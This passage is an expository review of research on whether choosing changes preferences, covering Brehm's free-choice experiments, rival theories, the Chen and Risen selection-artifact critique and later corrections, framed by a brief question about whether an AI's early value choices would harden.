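# Do choices change preferences? Dissonance research, its statistical critique, and the question of whether an AI's early value choices would harden

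## The question, the theories and the classic experiments

Choice-induced preference change is a change in how much a person wants something, caused by having chosen or rejected it. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly using small decisions about things like household goods, records and art prints. They proposed that choices influence preferences as well as reflecting them, so that someone who takes a toaster because they like it then likes it more because they took it.

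The idea matters most for near-ties, choices between options that a person values about equally. Small things can decide such a choice, like a passing mood or which of two coats the shop assistant brings out first. If choosing has no effect on wanting, the shopper still values both coats about equally afterwards and might well pick the other one next time. If it does, she comes to want the coat she happened to pick more than the other, and the next choice between them is no longer close.

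A similar question arises for an AI system that revises its own goals. Such a system might find two of its values in conflict, with neither clearly stronger, and choose between them for slight reasons. By analogy with people, we might expect that first choice to harden, becoming more difficult to reverse simply because the system made it. Early accidents would then determine what the system values later. The analogy can be no stronger than the psychological evidence behind it, which comes from experiments on people.

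### Brehm's experiment

Jack Brehm ran the founding experiment for his doctorate at the University of Minnesota. His advisor, Leon Festinger, was then working out the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort said to arise when a person's thoughts or actions conflict. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Brehm reasoned that any choice between two attractive things must create some dissonance, because everything good about the rejected thing conflicts with having rejected it. The chooser can resolve the conflict by changing an attitude, belief or judgment, which psychologists call dissonance reduction. Here that would mean thinking better of the chosen thing and worse of the other. Brehm expected this change to be larger when the two things were closer in desirability. He also expected new information to aid the change by giving the chooser arguments for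 the choice she had already made.

He recruited 225 women, most of them second-year students, and told them that they were doing consumer research for several manufacturers. Each woman inspected eight new products worth roughly $15 to $30 each, including a toaster, a coffee-maker, a desk lamp, a stop watch and a portable radio, and rated their desirability on an eight-point scale. As payment, she could then take home one of two products. Brehm said that the pair had been chosen at random, but he chose it using her ratings. She had always rated one of the two fairly high. On average, she had rated the other about one point lower if the choice was meant to be difficult and about two and a half points lower if it was meant to be easy.

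Brehm boxed the chosen product, tied it with string and put it with the woman's belongings so that she would be sure she was getting it. The woman then read short research reports on four of the products, which mixed praise and complaint. About half of the women read about both products they had chosen between, and the rest read only about other products. Finally, with everything out of sight, each woman rated all eight products again. A separate group of 30 women made no choice. Brehm gave each of them a product she had rated about as highly as the other women had rated the ones they chose, to test whether owning a product was enough to make it more desirable.

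Psychologists call this sequence the free-choice paradigm: people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate the items again. Its standard measure is the spreading of alternatives, which Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, write as follows:

spreading = (second rating of chosen item − first rating of chosen item) − (second rating of rejected item − first rating of rejected item)

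Suppose a woman first rates the coffee-maker 6.0 and the lamp 5.5, chooses the coffee-maker, and later rates them 6.4 and 4.9. The coffee-maker's rating has risen by 0.4 and the lamp's has fallen by 0.6, so the spreading is 0.4 − (−0.6) = 1.0. This is how much the gap between the ratings has grown, from 0.5 to 1.5. If both ratings had risen by 0.4, the spreading would be zero, because an equal rise in both has nothing to do with which one she chose.

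Some experimenters ask for rankings instead of ratings and calculate spreading the same way. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), describe a common version in which people rank fifteen items and then choose between their seventh and their ninth. If someone chooses the seventh, then later ranks it fifth and the ninth item tenth, the chosen item has risen two places and the rejected one has fallen one, so the spreading is three.

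### What Brehm found

The table gives Brehm's average changes in rating, in points on the eight-point scale.

| Choice | Reports covered the woman's own options | Chosen (or given) item | Rejected item | Spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | No | +0.38 | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| Difficult | No | +0.26 | −0.66 | 0.92 |
| Easy | Yes | +0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Difficult | Yes | +0.38 | −0.41 | 0.79 |
| None (gift) | Yes | 0.00 | n/a | n/a |

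These figures are corrected for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift back toward the middle when people rate a second time. Brehm estimated that drift from the products that played no part in the choice and subtracted it. Among the women who made an easy choice and read about their own options, the raw ratings of the two options moved closer together, contrary to the theory, with a spreading of −0.37. The figure became positive only after the correction.

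Spreading was statistically significant in three of the four groups that made a choice. The gift group's ratings did not change, although earlier studies had found that people like an object more once someone gives it to them. Ownership also could not explain why ratings of the rejected product fell, since nobody owned it.

Greater spreading after difficult choices than after easy ones became the classic finding of this research. Brehm wrote that his data clearly supported it, but his results were more mixed. Among women who read about their own options, difficult choices produced 0.68 points more spreading than easy ones, a significant difference. Among the other women, the difference was 0.30 points and could have been chance. His prediction about new information failed, since spreading was, if anything, smaller among the women who read about their own options. Izuma and Murayama report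 in their review that later experiments typically reproduced the larger spreading after difficult choices, but they add that a statistical artifact would produce the same pattern.

Brehm left out 48 women because they chose the product they had rated lower. Such reversals are common, averaging about 25% of participants according to Chen and Risen. Brehm checked the 48 and concluded that leaving them out could not account for his main results. But excluding them meant that a woman's choice determined whether her ratings counted, a point critics raised half a century later.

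The other detail bears on a rival explanation, that people simply dislike conflict and push two close options apart to escape it. Brehm had accidentally offered 30 women a choice between similar products, such as a toaster and a sandwich grill, which let him separate the two ideas. Choosing between similar products can be agonizing, but it should create little dissonance, because the rejected one has few attractions that the chosen one lacks. (A choice between two identical cars would create almost none.) Among the women facing a difficult choice, 88% of those offered similar products reported some conflict, compared with 63% of those offered dissimilar ones. Yet only 27% of the similar-products group shifted their ratings in the predicted direction, compared with 59% of the other group. That fits dissonance better than conflict avoidance, but the similar-products group had only eleven women,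 and the difference was not statistically significant.

If Brehm was right about this, a choice between closely matched options creates dissonance only when each has merits the other lacks, because only then does the chooser give something up. Options can also be closely matched because they are nearly the same thing.

### Dissonance: the chooser justifies the choice

Festinger published the full theory in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). His later popular account, *Cognitive Dissonance* (1962), compares dissonance to hunger. Both are unpleasant states that push a person to act, although hunger is usually easier to relieve. A person can reduce dissonance by changing an opinion, changing a behavior, or distorting what she perceives. After a decision she cannot take back, she can no longer change the behavior, but she can still change her opinion of the options.

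The theory roughly measures how much dissonance a choice creates by dividing the number of dissonant elements by the number of all relevant elements, allowing for the importance of each (Cho, 2024, *A Review of Studies on the Neurocognitive Mechanism of Choice-Induced Judgment Change*). Suppose a shopper knows ten equally important facts about two radios. If nine favor the radio she buys, the ratio is one tenth. If six do, it is four tenths. When people choose the option their reasons favor overall, the ratio is highest if those reasons are almost evenly split. The theory therefore predicts more spreading after difficult choices. It also clearly predicts spreading after someone settles a near-tie arbitrarily, provided that the options differ and the decision is final.

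The finality of a choice matters a lot here, and Jon Jecker tested its role directly in an experiment at Stanford University that Festinger describes. High school girls rated twelve hit records and then chose one of two that they had rated as moderately attractive. All of them knew they had a slight chance of getting both. One group rated the records again before finding out what they would get. A second group received both records before rating again, and a third received only the record they had chosen. Ratings shifted systematically only in the third group. The average change was close to zero in the other two, even though those girls had also made a choice.

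Festinger concluded that dissonance reduction begins only after a decision is made and its outcome is clear. In his view, neither deliberating nor choosing is enough to produce it. The girls who ended up with both records had lost nothing, so they had nothing to justify. The theory therefore predicts little change when someone chooses provisionally between nearly equal options and expects to revisit the choice.

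Festinger's article also leaves a puzzle unresolved. It opens with a demonstration for parents, in which a parent gives a small child one of two equally attractive toys to keep and says that the other must go back to the store. Most children will say that they prefer the toy they are keeping. But the child did not choose the toy, so the demonstration is much closer to Brehm's gift condition, in which the ratings did not change.

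### Self-perception: the chooser draws a conclusion

In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed an explanation that doesn't involve discomfort. Someone who watches a shopper choose the coffee-maker over the lamp will conclude that she prefers the coffee-maker. Bem suggested that the shopper may learn about her own preferences in much the same way, by inferring them from her past behavior as an observer would. This process, called self-perception, applies mainly when a person's feelings are unclear to begin with, as they often are when two options are nearly tied.

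This account can explain spreading. When the shopper is asked to rate the products again, she considers what she knows about herself, including that she took the coffee-maker, and rates it higher. The account can also explain why spreading is greater after difficult choices. She learns something about herself by choosing between two products she liked about equally, but almost nothing new by taking one she already liked far better.

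Both theories predict the basic result, so it cannot decide between them. Researchers ran several tests in the late 1960s and early 1970s that were meant to settle the argument, but none did. The theories differ over what has to happen inside the person. In dissonance theory, the person must feel an unpleasant state that the change of preference relieves. In self-perception theory, she only has to consider what she did and see no outside cause that would explain it. A large payment is one such cause, and Bem used it to reinterpret Festinger's experiments on people who speak against their own opinions.

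The theories also differ on timing. Cho points out that, on Bem's account, preferences need not change at the moment of choice, because people infer them when asked for a second rating. Cho counts this against Bem's theory, citing brain studies in which preferences appear to shift while people are still deciding.

Self-perception theory predicts that a person who chooses arbitrarily between two options she likes about equally will take the choice as evidence of what she likes if something trivial swayed her without her noticing. She has no reason to infer a preference if she knows that a coin toss decided it.

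### Constructed preferences: there may have been little to change

Both theories assume that the person had a preference before the choice, even a faint one. Another line of research questions that assumption. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic argues that preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches, because people construct them when asked, and the way of asking affects the result.

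His main evidence is the preference reversal. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets, played with chips worth 25 cents each. In one pair, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24. The riskier bet gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both bets are worth exactly nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose each about equally often. But when the same people named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they priced the riskier one higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher.

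So the choice implied one preference and the price implied another. Economists suspected a flaw in the method. David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the finding, with better incentives and controls for thirteen possible objections, but they still found the reversals. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That limits the claim somewhat, since people construct preferences loosely when they have little practice or feedback and face little penalty for inconsistency.

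Slovic also describes experiments on another kind of exact tie. Participants first adjusted pairs of options until the two seemed equal in value, then chose between them in a later session. Their choices were not random, so options that tied on one measure evidently did not tie on another. This is a reason to be careful about calling a choice arbitrary just because the options were rated equally.

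If people build their preferences as they decide, then choosing can itself shape those preferences. In their review of this literature, Simon and colleagues (2008) note the observation that people change their preferences while making decisions. Festinger placed the change after the decision. Both could be right, since a preference could form during a decision and shift again once the decision is final, but testing each position means looking for change at a different time.

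Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences*, extend the idea to later choices. In their account, a person overlooks a passing circumstance that influenced her action, takes the action as a sign of a stable preference, and remembers that preference the next time she chooses. They call this "self-herding" because she follows her own earlier behavior much as people follow a crowd. The first action becomes an arbitrary reference point for her later choices.

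In one of their examples, experimenters asked people whether they would buy a bottle of wine at a price set by the last two digits of their social security number. The participants then bid in an auction, and those with higher numbers bid more. Yet the participants' later bids for other bottles were orderly, with higher bids for better wines, as if their tastes were settled. In an example from outside the laboratory, enrollment at a college depended on whether applicants had happened to visit in sunshine or in rain.

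This account comes closest to describing hardening, since it explains how an accident could keep influencing a whole series of decisions. The evidence for that step is limited. People in the wine experiment saw a number as well as making a decision, and the number alone may have raised or lowered their bids. Ariely and Norton also do not claim to know how the influence of past behavior changes over the series. The memory of it might matter early on and then give way as people learn what they enjoy, or it might gain influence as it comes to mind more readily. They also leave open whether the wine becomes more enjoyable or people merely misjudge how much they will enjoy it.

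### How large the effect seemed

Psychologists compare experiments that use different scales by converting the results to an effect size, usually d. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If people who chose show an average of half a point more spreading than people who did not, and the scores have a standard deviation of one point, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

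The effect size that came to represent the older research is d = 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.66). Izuma and Murayama take it from Kenworthy and colleagues' 2011 meta-analysis of 18 studies, *A trans-paradigm theoretical synthesis of cognitive dissonance theory*. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts about 73% of one group above the average of the other. This is a respectable effect by the standards of psychology, and it agreed with what most researchers in the field then believed.

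There were reasons for caution even then. The meta-analysis covered five kinds of dissonance experiment, and the average for free choice alone was 0.59, with a wider interval of 0.46 to 0.73. The studies came from a small number of journals and had all reported significant results, and selecting studies this way tends to inflate the average. Kenworthy and colleagues also tested several models of what drives the effects, and none of them supported Festinger's idea that discomfort links the conflict to the change of attitude. Guilt predicted the size of the effects much better.

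Chen and Risen raised a more basic objection. They proved that the free-choice procedure will show spreading even in people whose preferences never change. Estimates of the effect have since fallen, but not to zero. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman and colleagues (2021) pooled 43 studies designed to avoid the problem and found an effect of d = 0.40.

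## The statistical critique: spreading without any change of preference

A rating is an imperfect measure of how much someone wants a thing. People rush, misjudge or use the scale loosely, and someone who rates the same items twice rarely gives exactly the same answers. A choice is also an imperfect measure, but it adds information. If a woman rates two mugs equally and then takes the blue one, she probably liked it slightly more before she chose. When she rates the mugs again, we should expect her to rate the blue one higher, whether or not choosing it had any effect on her.

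In the free-choice paradigm, the choice that sorts items into chosen and rejected also reveals people's preferences. Items that people underrated the first time therefore tend to be chosen, and items they overrated tend to be rejected. Errors in the second rating are unrelated to those in the first, so the two groups' average ratings move apart even if preferences stay fixed. This spreading is called the selection artifact.

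### A worked example

Suppose the woman rates both mugs 7, but each rating is off by one point, so each mug's true value to her is either 6 or 8, with equal chance. These true values never change, and her second ratings match them on average. The table shows how much higher she will then rate the chosen mug than the rejected one.

| True values | Chance | Gap if she always takes the better mug | Gap if she takes the better mug 80% of the time |
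|---|---|---|---|
| Both 6 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both 8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| One 6, one 8 | 1/2 | 2 | (0.8 × 2) − (0.2 × 2) = 1.2 |
| Average | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The first ratings were equal, so these gaps are the spreading. If she always takes the better mug, its rating rises on average from 7 to 7.5 and the other's falls to 6.5. An experimenter who compared this average spreading of 1.0 with zero would conclude that choosing had changed her preferences. The numbers are invented, but the spreading is about as large as Brehm reported on his eight-point scale.

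The artifact shrinks as her choices become less reliable. If she took the mug she preferred only half the time, a researcher could learn nothing about her preferences from her choice, and the expected spreading would be zero.

### Chen and Risen's proof

Keith Chen circulated this argument in a 2008 working paper, and he and Risen then developed it into a theorem. Below, u is the true strength of a person's preference for an item, r is a rating, and E is the expected average over many people. The theorem depends on three assumptions.

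- **Ratings track preference.** A person's rating of an item equals its true value on average: E[r(i) | u(i)] = u(i). A weaker version requires only that someone who prefers item i to item j is more likely than not to rate i higher.
- **Choices track preference.** Someone who prefers i to j chooses i more than half the time: Pr(chooses i | u(i) > u(j)) > 1/2.
- **Ratings are noisy.** If someone rates i above j, she probably prefers i, but not certainly: 1/2 < Pr(u(i) > u(j) | r(i) > r(j)) < 1.

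None of these is controversial. In one of Chen and Risen's experiments, the correlation between people's first and second rankings averaged 0.86, so the rankings clearly measured something, but imperfectly.

The proof then goes as follows.

1. An experimenter offers a choice between i and j, which the person first rated D points apart, with i higher. Call the gap in the second ratings G, so that G = r₂(i) − r₂(j).
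2. If the person chooses i, the spreading is G − D. If she chooses j, it is D − G.
3. The expected spreading is therefore Pr(i) × (E[G | i] − D) + Pr(j) × (D − E[G | j]), where Pr(i) is the share of people who choose i and E[G | i] is their average second gap.
4. Preferences are fixed, so the average gap over everyone should be the same the second time: E[G] = D.
5. This overall average combines the people who chose i with the people who chose j: Pr(i) × E[G | i] + Pr(j) × E[G | j] = D. Both groups contain some people, because ratings are noisy.
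6. People who chose i like it more, relative to j, than people who chose j do. They will also tend to rate it further ahead: E[G | i] > E[G | j].
7. If two unequal numbers average out to D, one is above D and the other is below it: E[G | i] > D > E[G | j].
8. Both terms in step 3 are therefore positive, and so is the expected spreading.

For example, suppose that 100 people rate i one point above j. Later, 75 choose i and 25 choose j. On the second rating, the 75 put i ahead by 1.4 points on average, while the 25 put it behind by 0.2. The overall gap is still 1.0, because 0.75 × 1.4 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 1.0. But the spreading is 0.4 for the first group and 1.2 for the second, an average of 0.6 across all 100 people.

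The proof assumes that preferences never change, but the problem also arises if some people change their minds between the first rating and the choice. They would then choose the item they had come to prefer and rate it higher afterwards. Chen and Risen point out that this would also look like an effect of choosing, although the change came before the choice.

Step 4 is the weak point. Chen and Risen knew it was a simplification and replaced it in an appendix, but the main mathematical criticism of their paper still targeted it.

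### Why the usual control groups do not help

Many researchers compared people who chose between two items with a control group who rated everything twice without choosing. The control group had no chosen item, so researchers measured how much the rating gap grew between the item each person first rated higher and the other item. To make the groups comparable, they dropped choosers who had picked the item they first rated lower. Brehm dropped 48 women for this reason.

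In the example, that means dropping the 25 people who chose j. The remaining 75 have an average second gap of 1.4, so their spreading is 0.4. The control group still includes people who would have chosen j as well as those who would have chosen i, so its average gap stays at 1.0 and its spreading is zero. The experimenter created the whole difference by removing the people who chose j from one group and leaving their counterparts in the other. Chen and Risen note that critics had complained about these exclusions since 1964, mostly on narrower statistical grounds.

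Giving the control group one of the items, as Brehm did, does not solve the problem either. Brehm decided which product each woman received, so the gift was not evidence of which one she would have picked. A choice is evidence of that, so we cannot use the control group's ratings to estimate how much spreading to expect after a choice.

A better comparison group would make the same choice, but only after rating the items twice. Chen and Risen ran such experiments and found that the ratings spread apart before anyone had chosen.

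### Stickers, candies and the right baseline

The same mistake is easier to see when researchers measure a second choice instead of a second rating. In *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) designed such an experiment for four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys, who cannot easily rate long lists of items.

Thirty children rated foam stickers by matching them to six faces, which ranged from a straight mouth to a large smile, until the experimenter had found at least two sets of three stickers that the child liked equally. Half of the children then chose between two stickers from a set, A and B. Next they chose between the one they had rejected and the third sticker, C. The experimenter gave the other children A or B at random, and they then chose between the remaining sticker and C.

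Children who had made the first choice took the sticker they had rejected only 37% of the time. Children who had been given a sticker instead took the leftover one 53% of the time. Egan and colleagues had expected 50% in both groups if choosing had no effect. They concluded that rejecting a sticker had made the children like it less.

However, a six-point scale cannot capture every difference in liking. A child with even slight preferences among the three stickers could rank them in any of six orders.

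| True order, best to worst | Possible after choosing A over B? | Winner between B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | B |
| A, C, B | Yes | C |
| C, A, B | Yes | C |
| B, A, C | No | n/a |
| B, C, A | No | n/a |
| C, B, A | No | n/a |

A child's choice of A over B rules out three of the six possible rankings of A, B and C. B beats C in only one of the remaining three, so if preferences are fixed, about 33% of children should choose B over C. The observed figure was slightly higher, at 37%. In the group that received stickers the experimenter had picked at random, no rankings are ruled out, so the expected figure is 50%, close to the 53% observed.

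The monkeys' results are harder to explain this way. Six capuchins chose among M&M candies in colors that they had retrieved about equally quickly in earlier tests. When offered the leftover color and a new one, they took the new one on 60.0% of trials if they had chosen the first candy themselves, but on only 38.3% if the experimenter had given it to them. In the first pair of sessions, the experimenter used the same three colors both times and gave the monkey the color it had previously chosen, so the leftover color was the same in both. Fixed preferences would therefore produce the same result in both sessions. Egan and colleagues suggest that the monkeys saw the experimenter keep one candy and concluded that it must be the better one. If so, the control condition changed what the monkeys wanted, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of choosing.

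Brad Sagarin and John Skowronski (2009, *In pursuit of the proper null*) disputed the baseline for the children. They argued that 66.7% for C is correct only if children always choose the option they prefer. It also requires their preferences to be perfectly transitive, meaning that a child who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Any failure of either condition moves the baseline toward 50%.

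The objection is correct, and it makes a noticeable difference. If children's preferences are fixed and they pick their preferred sticker 90% of the time in both choices, 61% should choose C. If they pick it 80% of the time, 56% should. Egan and colleagues observed 63%, more than either figure. But only fifteen children made the first choice, and the standard error was nearly six percentage points, so the result is compatible with any of these baselines. The objection reduces the expected artifact without removing it. Chen and Risen answered that experimenters should control for what choices reveal about preferences instead of guessing how much it matters.

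Steinar Holden, an economist at the University of Oslo, independently found the same flaw and described it in Holden (2008), *Testing for Cognitive Dissonance*. He then repeated the sticker experiment with 43 children, as reported in Holden (2009), *How Prevalent is Post-Decision Dissonance?*. He added a question before each choice, in which the experimenter asked whether the child liked the two stickers equally or liked one better.

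In 223 cases, the child preferred one sticker to the other in each choice. Children chose the new sticker in 64.6% of these cases, compared with the 66.7% that fixed preferences predict, so these choices gave no sign of change. In 86 cases, the child called the first two stickers equal. If so, the first choice revealed nothing about the child's preferences, and the correct baseline was 50%. Children chose the new sticker in 60.5% of these cases (95% confidence interval 49.9% to 71.0%).

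That second result would make sense if choosing changed preferences only when the options were nearly tied. But Holden considers it less reliable than the first, because children may call stickers equal when they slightly prefer one. The correct baseline would then be above 50%, possibly high enough to explain the result. The confidence interval is also probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 86 choices were independent, although only 33 children made them.

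### A simulation that reproduces the classic findings

Researchers can't observe true preferences in a real experiment, so Izuma and Murayama simulated one. In each of 10,000 runs, ten artificial participants rated 80 items on a ten-point scale, chose between pairs and rated the items again. Every item had a fixed true value, and the program added random noise to it to produce each rating. Participants were likely, but not certain, to choose the better item.

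When the participants chose between two attractive items they had first rated the same, the ratings spread apart, mainly because the rejected item's rating fell. When they chose between two unattractive items, the ratings spread about as much, but mainly because the chosen item's rating rose. Easy choices between an attractive item and an unattractive one produced no noticeable spreading.

Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, because people have something to justify when they reject an attractive item or choose an unattractive one, but not when they choose a good item over a bad one. In the simulation, the pattern comes from regression to the mean, the drift of extreme ratings that Brehm corrected for. People have often overrated the items they rate highly, so both attractive items tend to fall in the second rating. Selection works against this fall for the chosen item and adds to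 it for the rejected one. Unattractive items tend to rise, and selection adds to the rise for the chosen item and works against it for the rejected one.

Chen and Risen also prove that the artifact should be larger for difficult choices. If someone rated two items far apart, she will almost certainly choose the higher one, so her choice reveals almost nothing new about her preferences. Regression also pulls widely separated ratings closer together, which reduces the spreading further. The classic finding that difficult choices produce more spreading than easy ones therefore does not show, by itself, that dissonance causes the difference. To test this, researchers would need to have people make the easy and difficult choices only after both ratings. If the difficult choices still show more spreading, choosing cannot have caused the difference.

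Izuma and Murayama then varied the amount of noise at each stage. Noise in the first rating increases the artifact, because two items with the same rating can then differ more in true value. Noise in the choice reduces it, because choices then depend less on true value. Noise in the second rating also reduces it, which Izuma and Murayama attribute to the noise masking the true difference. But random errors should cancel out in an average, so this reduction probably depends on the limits of the ten-point scale, which leave little room for errors above 10 or below 1. When they increased the noise in both ratings together, the artifact first grew and then shrank.

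The size of the artifact therefore varies between experiments, so researchers cannot correct an old result by subtracting a standard amount. They would need to know how noisy the ratings and choices were in that study, and most older studies were not designed to measure this.

### Where the theorem fails

The theorem as Chen and Risen stated it is false. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that all three of its assumptions can hold while the expected spreading is negative.

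The mistake is in step 4, which requires the gap between two items' ratings to stay the same if preferences are fixed. Suppose someone rates two items five points apart on the first occasion. Probably part of that gap is real and part is measurement error, so the next gap will tend to be smaller even if her preferences haven't changed.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi's counterexample has two items. The first is equally likely to have a true value of 1, 2 or 3, and the second 2, 3 or 4. Each rating is one point too high or one point too low, each with probability β, and otherwise correct. When the true values differ, the person chooses the worse item with probability ε. If she initially rates the second item two points above the first, the expected gap when she rates them again is 2/(1 + β), which is always less than 2, and the expected spreading is negative for every level of noise the model allows.

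With β = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give a gap of 1.67 between the second ratings and a spreading of −0.20. If the same imaginary people first rate the two items equally, the spreading is +0.47. The free-choice paradigm can therefore exaggerate or hide an effect of choosing, depending on how far apart the first ratings are.

Selection still increases spreading here, but not enough to outweigh the regression, so the figure is negative. If these people had rated the items twice without choosing, the gap would have shrunk from 2 to 1.67, a spreading of −0.33. Selection raises this to −0.20.

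In their appendix, Chen and Risen deal with this by comparing spreading with the change in a group that made no choice, rather than with zero. They argue that the choosers will always show more spreading. Alós-Ferrer and Shi reject this version too. Their counterexample uses two items that start with equal ratings, although one was likely to be better from the outset. If people often choose the worse item, they can show less spreading than people who made no choice.

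That case is unusual. In the notation of the proof, the difference between the two groups is 2 × Pr(j) × (D − E[G | j]). It is positive whenever people who choose the lower-rated item rate the other item ahead by less, on average, the second time than the first. This follows if choices are informative and the average gap does not grow, as is usual when regression pulls ratings together. The amended claim is therefore not true in general, but it holds in a wide range of ordinary experiments.

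Alós-Ferrer and Shi also prove that the original claim is correct when people give both items exactly the same first rating. They keep the assumptions that ratings and choices track preference, and add that equal ratings do not always mean equal preferences. The errors in the ratings and in the choice must also be independent of one another. The expected spreading is then

p(i) × E(i) × Q(i) + p(j) × E(j) × Q(j)

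Here p(i) is the chance that the person truly prefers i, E(i) is the average true difference when she does, and Q(i) is how much more often she then chooses i than j. The terms for j work the same way. In the mug example with 80% accuracy, each mug has a one-in-four chance of being the better one, the difference is 2, and Q is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Each half of the formula is 0.25 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the total is 0.6, as in the table.

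The result also holds for small differences in rating under reasonable conditions, but what counts as small depends on the scale. In 60,000 simulated experiments with ratings from 1 to 19, Alós-Ferrer and Shi found that spreading was already negative for items two points apart.

They agree with Chen and Risen that the paradigm is flawed, since a sound test should show no change in people whose preferences are fixed. But they view the older research more favorably. They argue that if those studies had measured only an artifact, negative results should have been common. Researchers instead found positive spreading for decades, so choosing probably does change preferences, even if individual studies often overestimated the effect.

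## Experiments that measure the artifact and subtract it

A choice reveals something about a person's preferences whenever she makes it, so researchers can measure the selection artifact by moving the choice to the end. Free-choice experiments normally use the choose-between order, in which people rate the items, choose, and then rate them again. In the choose-last order, people rate the items twice and then choose. The researcher sorts the items into chosen and rejected in the same way for both groups and calculates the spreading from the first rating to the second. The choice can't have caused any of the spreading in the choose-last group, because it came after both ratings.

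Spreading in the choose-last group therefore estimates the artifact. Spreading in the choose-between group contains the artifact plus any effect of choosing, so the difference between the groups estimates that effect. In the earlier mug example, fixed preferences produced a spreading of 0.6 when people took the better mug 80% of the time. If a choose-between group showed a spreading of 0.9, a traditional experimenter would have attributed all 0.9 points to choosing, but subtracting the artifact's 0.6 leaves 0.3.

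The researcher learns what people in both groups choose, so she can keep everyone in the analysis, including those who choose the item they first rated lower.

### Chen and Risen's two studies

Chen and Risen ran the first of these experiments with 80 students at the University of Chicago. Each student ranked fifteen postcard-sized art prints by how much they wanted to own them, chose between the prints in six pairs, ranked the original fifteen again, and then chose from six more pairs. One of the twelve pairs contained the prints that the student had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half of the students, assigned at random, chose between these two before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. The other eleven pairs contained only new prints.

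Chen and Risen told the students that they would receive one of their choices as a full-sized poster. For the second study, they recruited 100 students, cut the choices to one before the second ranking and one after it, and promised everyone the print they chose. The table shows how many places the chosen and rejected prints moved apart.

| | Study 1, choose-between | Study 1, choose-last | Study 2, choose-between | Study 2, choose-last |
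|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.20 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 0.94 |
| Students who chose their 7th-ranked print | 1.36 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 0.61 |
| Students who chose their 9th-ranked print | 4.17 | 3.36 | 4.18 | 2.00 |
| Share who chose their 9th-ranked print | 30% | 28% | 22% | 24% |

In Study 1, the choose-last group's rankings spread by 1.75 places before anyone had chosen between the two prints. That is 80% of the spreading in the other group, and the 0.45-place difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

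The choose-last group's changes in ranking are hard to explain as self-justification. These students did not know they would have to choose between the two prints, so they had no reason to prepare for the choice. They might conceivably have felt dissonance about having ranked one print above the other, but that should have led all of them to move the seventh print further ahead of the ninth. The students who later chose the ninth print had moved the two in the opposite direction.

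The older method would have given the wrong answer on the same data. An experimenter following Brehm's procedure would have dropped the 12 students in the choose-between group who chose their ninth-ranked print. Among the remaining 28, the seventh-ranked print had gained an average of 1.36 places on the ninth. The experimenter would have kept all 40 students in the other group, treating them as people who had made no choice. Their seventh-ranked print had lost an average of 0.10 places on the ninth. The difference is statistically significant (p = .046), so the experimenter would have reported that choosing changes preferences. When all 40 students in each group are included, the seventh-ranked print lost an average of 0.30 places in the choose-between group and 0.10 in the other.

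Chen and Risen suspected that Study 1 was not a fair test of dissonance. The students made twelve choices and expected only one poster, so each choice had about an 8% chance of mattering. Chen and Risen therefore guaranteed the chosen print in Study 2. The choose-between group then showed about twice as much spreading as the choose-last group, and the difference of one place came close to significance (p = .06).

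These two studies are too small to support Festinger's claim that choosing changes preferences only when the outcome is certain. Calculated from the reported standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of choosing runs from about −0.9 to 1.8 places in Study 1 and from about −0.1 to 2.1 in Study 2. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the guarantee may have made no difference. Combining the two studies, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an effect of about 0.8 places and an interval from just below zero to 1.6.

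Chen and Risen's experiments are therefore good evidence that the artifact is real and large, but weak evidence about whether any effect remains once it is removed. The confidence interval in Study 1 includes effects larger than the artifact itself, so the study's failure to find an effect doesn't show that there is none, though readers sometimes take it that way.

### Items that people never choose between

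Another way to avoid the artifact is to compare two items that people never choose between directly. *Choices and preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues, 2012) used this implicit-choice design. Participants rated 80 items, chose between pairs of them, and then rated all 80 again.

Suppose a woman rates a blue mug and a green mug both 6. The experimenters ask her to choose between the blue mug and a jug she rated 7, and between the green mug and a bowl she rated 5. She will probably reject the blue mug and take the green one. If choosing changes preferences, she should later rate the green mug above the blue one, although she never chose between them. Alós-Ferrer and Shi explain that chance determines which mug is paired with the higher-rated item, so the green mug is no more likely than the blue one to have been her favorite beforehand.

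Izuma and Murayama objected that the design still lets some information about the participant's preferences affect the results. She might choose the blue mug over the jug, or the bowl over the green mug, when the experimenters had predicted the opposite. When either happened, the experimenters left all four items out of the main analysis, so the exclusion depended on her preferences, as Brehm's did.

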